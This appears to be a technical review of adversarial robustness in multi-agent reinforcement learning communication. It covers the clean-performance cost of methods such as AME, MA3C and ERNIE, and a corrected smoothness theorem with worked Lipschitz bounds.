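CroMAC's scores in Traffic Junction show how much results can vary. It succeeded in 31% of unattacked episodes, but in 46% under random changes to the messages and 42% under one of the FGSM attacks. Either these differences are noise, or the policy was so poor that random changes to the messages improved its performance. CroMAC's 5-point and 6-point deficits against AME on the first two tasks could easily be noise too, but AME's deficits on the other two are too large to be noise.

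### AME's loss as the subsets shrink

When an agent receives eight messages, each sender appears in $k/8$ of the subsets of size $k$. If AME reduces the influence of one false message, it therefore reduces by the same amount the influence of a sender that has information no other sender has.

Sun and colleagues found this trade-off in FoodCollector, where the reward without attacks fell as $k$ decreased. The loss should depend on how long information stays useful. At $k = 2$, an agent in training has a 25% chance of reading a particular sender's message at each step. If the sender repeats the message for ten steps and the agent remembers what it reads, the chance of reading it at least once is 94%. That is enough for the location of food that doesn't move, but a warning that is useful for only two steps has a 44% chance of being read in time.

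Sun and colleagues suggest training policies for several values of $k$ and switching to one with a smaller $k$ when the team needs more robustness. If the agents have some way to recognize attacks, this would confine much of the loss to periods when they suspect one.

### Three causes of clean loss

One cause is that receivers learn to discount their messages. Suppose car A's camera indicates the right action 80% of the time and B's message does so 95% of the time, with independent errors. When the two disagree, A does best to follow the more reliable one. If an attacker reverses the message in a fraction $q$ of training episodes, and A can't tell which, the message is right with probability

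$$0.95(1-q) + 0.05q = 0.95 - 0.9q$$

When $q$ exceeds one sixth, A learns to follow its camera, and its clean accuracy drops from 95% to 80%, the score it would have with no communication. Below one sixth, clean accuracy does not drop. The attack rate in training is in effect an assumption about how often attacks will happen after deployment, so a designer who attacks every training episode is assuming that every episode after deployment will be attacked too.

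Small changes are less damaging because they leave most of the message readable. MA3C's team faces an attacker in every episode of its adversarial training, yet it loses an average of only 1 point when messages are not attacked. Such training can also go badly, as it did for one of Guo and colleagues' teams of agents, which won far more games under attack than without one.

Spacing messages apart causes a second kind of loss because it leaves fewer usable signals. If B reports a distance of up to 90 metres with ten evenly spaced signals, A knows the distance to within 4.5 metres. With three signals, A knows it only to within 15 metres, so it has to wait for some cars that are far enough away.

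Robustness can also use network capacity that isn't needed when messages are not attacked. The network has to give the right answer throughout a region around each message, not just at the message itself, which generally requires a more complicated function. Bukharin and colleagues prove that a wide enough network can closely approximate a smooth target function while staying nearly as smooth as the target. But the width in their theorem grows quickly with the number of inputs $d$. Reducing the approximation error tenfold multiplies the width by $10^{d/(\alpha-1)}$, where $\alpha$ measures how many times the target can be differentiated. With ten inputs, that is a factor of 100 for $\alpha = 6$ and ten billion for $\alpha = 2$. Practical networks do much better than this, though in the Pong tests by Barbara and colleagues, the performance lost without attacks at a given Lipschitz limit depended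 heavily on the architecture.

### Why light adversarial training can help

In image classification, adversarial training often lowers accuracy on images that have not been attacked. Tu and colleagues found that altered messages are easier to recover from than attacks on a single agent's input, presumably because the unaltered messages describe the same scene.

A mild attack can also work as extra training data. It discourages the receiver from relying on small numbers in a message that happen to predict the right answer in the training scenes but not in new ones. This is most useful when data are limited. The vehicle detectors were trained on about 47,000 frames from recorded drives, which probably contain far fewer distinct situations. A stronger attack also discourages the receiver from using small numbers that carry real information, which may be why the score on unattacked messages fell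 slightly as the number of attackers in training rose. The differences in AP are too small to confirm this explanation.

Agents that learn in a simulator can generate new episodes, so overfitting to a fixed dataset is less of a problem, but a penalty may still help them learn. Adding ERNIE to COMA raised the reward in the traffic-light task without attacks by about 16 points, more than four standard errors over five runs. However, Bukharin and colleagues chose the penalty's weight by grid search, and they trained the agents for only five episodes of 3,000 simulator steps each. COMA alone might have caught up with longer training.

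### The clean cost of a smooth policy

The ERNIE paper's theorem on smooth, nearly optimal policies also shows how the clean loss depends on the smoothness required. Let all rewards lie between −1 and 1, and let the reward and the next-state probabilities have Lipschitz constants $L_r$ and $L_P$ with respect to the state. Any policy's action values then have a constant of at most

$$L_Q = L_r + \frac{\gamma L_P}{1-\gamma}$$

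For any $\eta > 0$, the theorem says that some policy $\pi$ satisfies

$$V^*(s) - V^{\pi}(s) \le \frac{2\eta}{1-\gamma} \quad\text{with Lipschitz constant}\quad L = \frac{|\mathcal{A}|\log|\mathcal{A}|\;L_Q}{\eta}$$

where $V^*$ is the optimal value and $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions. The policy in the proof is a softmax that picks each action with probability proportional to $\exp(\beta Q^*(s,a))$, where $Q^*$ is the optimal action value and $\beta = \log|\mathcal{A}|/\eta$. A large $\eta$ makes the probabilities change gently from state to state, but gives worse actions more probability.

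The limit on lost value under attack, $2L\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$, changes in the opposite direction. The table uses two actions, $\gamma = 0.9$, $L_Q = 10$ and a budget of $\varepsilon = 0.001$. The largest possible loss is 20.

| η | Limit on clean loss | Lipschitz constant | Limit on further loss under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 277 | 55 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 69 | 14 |
| 0.37 | 7.4 | 37 | 7.5 |
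| 1 | 20 | 14 | 2.8 |

The sum of the two limits is smallest near $\eta = 0.37$, where it is about 15. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the smallest sum is about 149, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee there.

The published proof contains a mistake. It states that actions at least $\eta$ worse than the best have a total probability of at most $\eta$. With two actions exactly $\eta$ apart, the worse one has a probability of one third, however small $\eta$ is. The theorem is still true, by a shorter argument. If $H$ is the entropy of the softmax's action probabilities, then

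$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[Q^*(s,a)] + \frac{H}{\beta} = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\sum_a e^{\beta Q^*(s,a)} \ge \max_a Q^*(s,a)$$

Since $H \le \log|\mathcal{A}|$, the policy loses at most $\log|\mathcal{A}|/\beta = \eta$ at each state and at most $\eta/(1-\gamma)$ in total, which is half the stated limit. The factor $|\mathcal{A}|$ in the Lipschitz constant is also unnecessary, because the absolute changes in a softmax's probabilities add up to at most $\beta$ times the largest change in any action value. Together, these changes reduce the constant needed for a clean loss of at most 1 from 277 to 69.

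### Smoothness in the state and in the message

The theorem applies to a policy that takes the state as input, and assumes that nearby states have similar rewards and similar consequences. Bukharin and colleagues argue that many environments are smooth except in a few places, such as the moment a simulated spacecraft lands or crashes, so favouring smooth policies should reduce performance only slightly. This argument doesn't carry over to learned messages, because the encoder determines which situations get nearby vectors.

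Suppose B's message is part of the state, and car A loses a reward of 1 by going when B's road is busy and loses nothing by going when it is clear. If B sends 0.5 for busy and −0.5 for clear, the reward for going changes by 1 over a distance of 1, so $L_r$ is at least 1. If B sends 0.05 and −0.05 instead, the same change happens over a distance of 0.1, so $L_r$ is at least 10, even though the roads and cars are the same.

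The clean loss changes accordingly. Let A's action probabilities have a Lipschitz constant of at most $L$, let the two messages be a distance $d$ apart and equally likely, and let A have no other information. A's clean accuracy can then be at most

$$\min\Big(1,\; \frac{1}{2} + \frac{Ld}{4}\Big)$$

With $L = 4$, A can be right every time if the messages are 1 apart, but only 60% of the time if they are 0.1 apart. An encoder that trains along with the receiver can avoid this loss by moving the messages apart. If the encoder is frozen, the receiver must give up either accuracy or smoothness.
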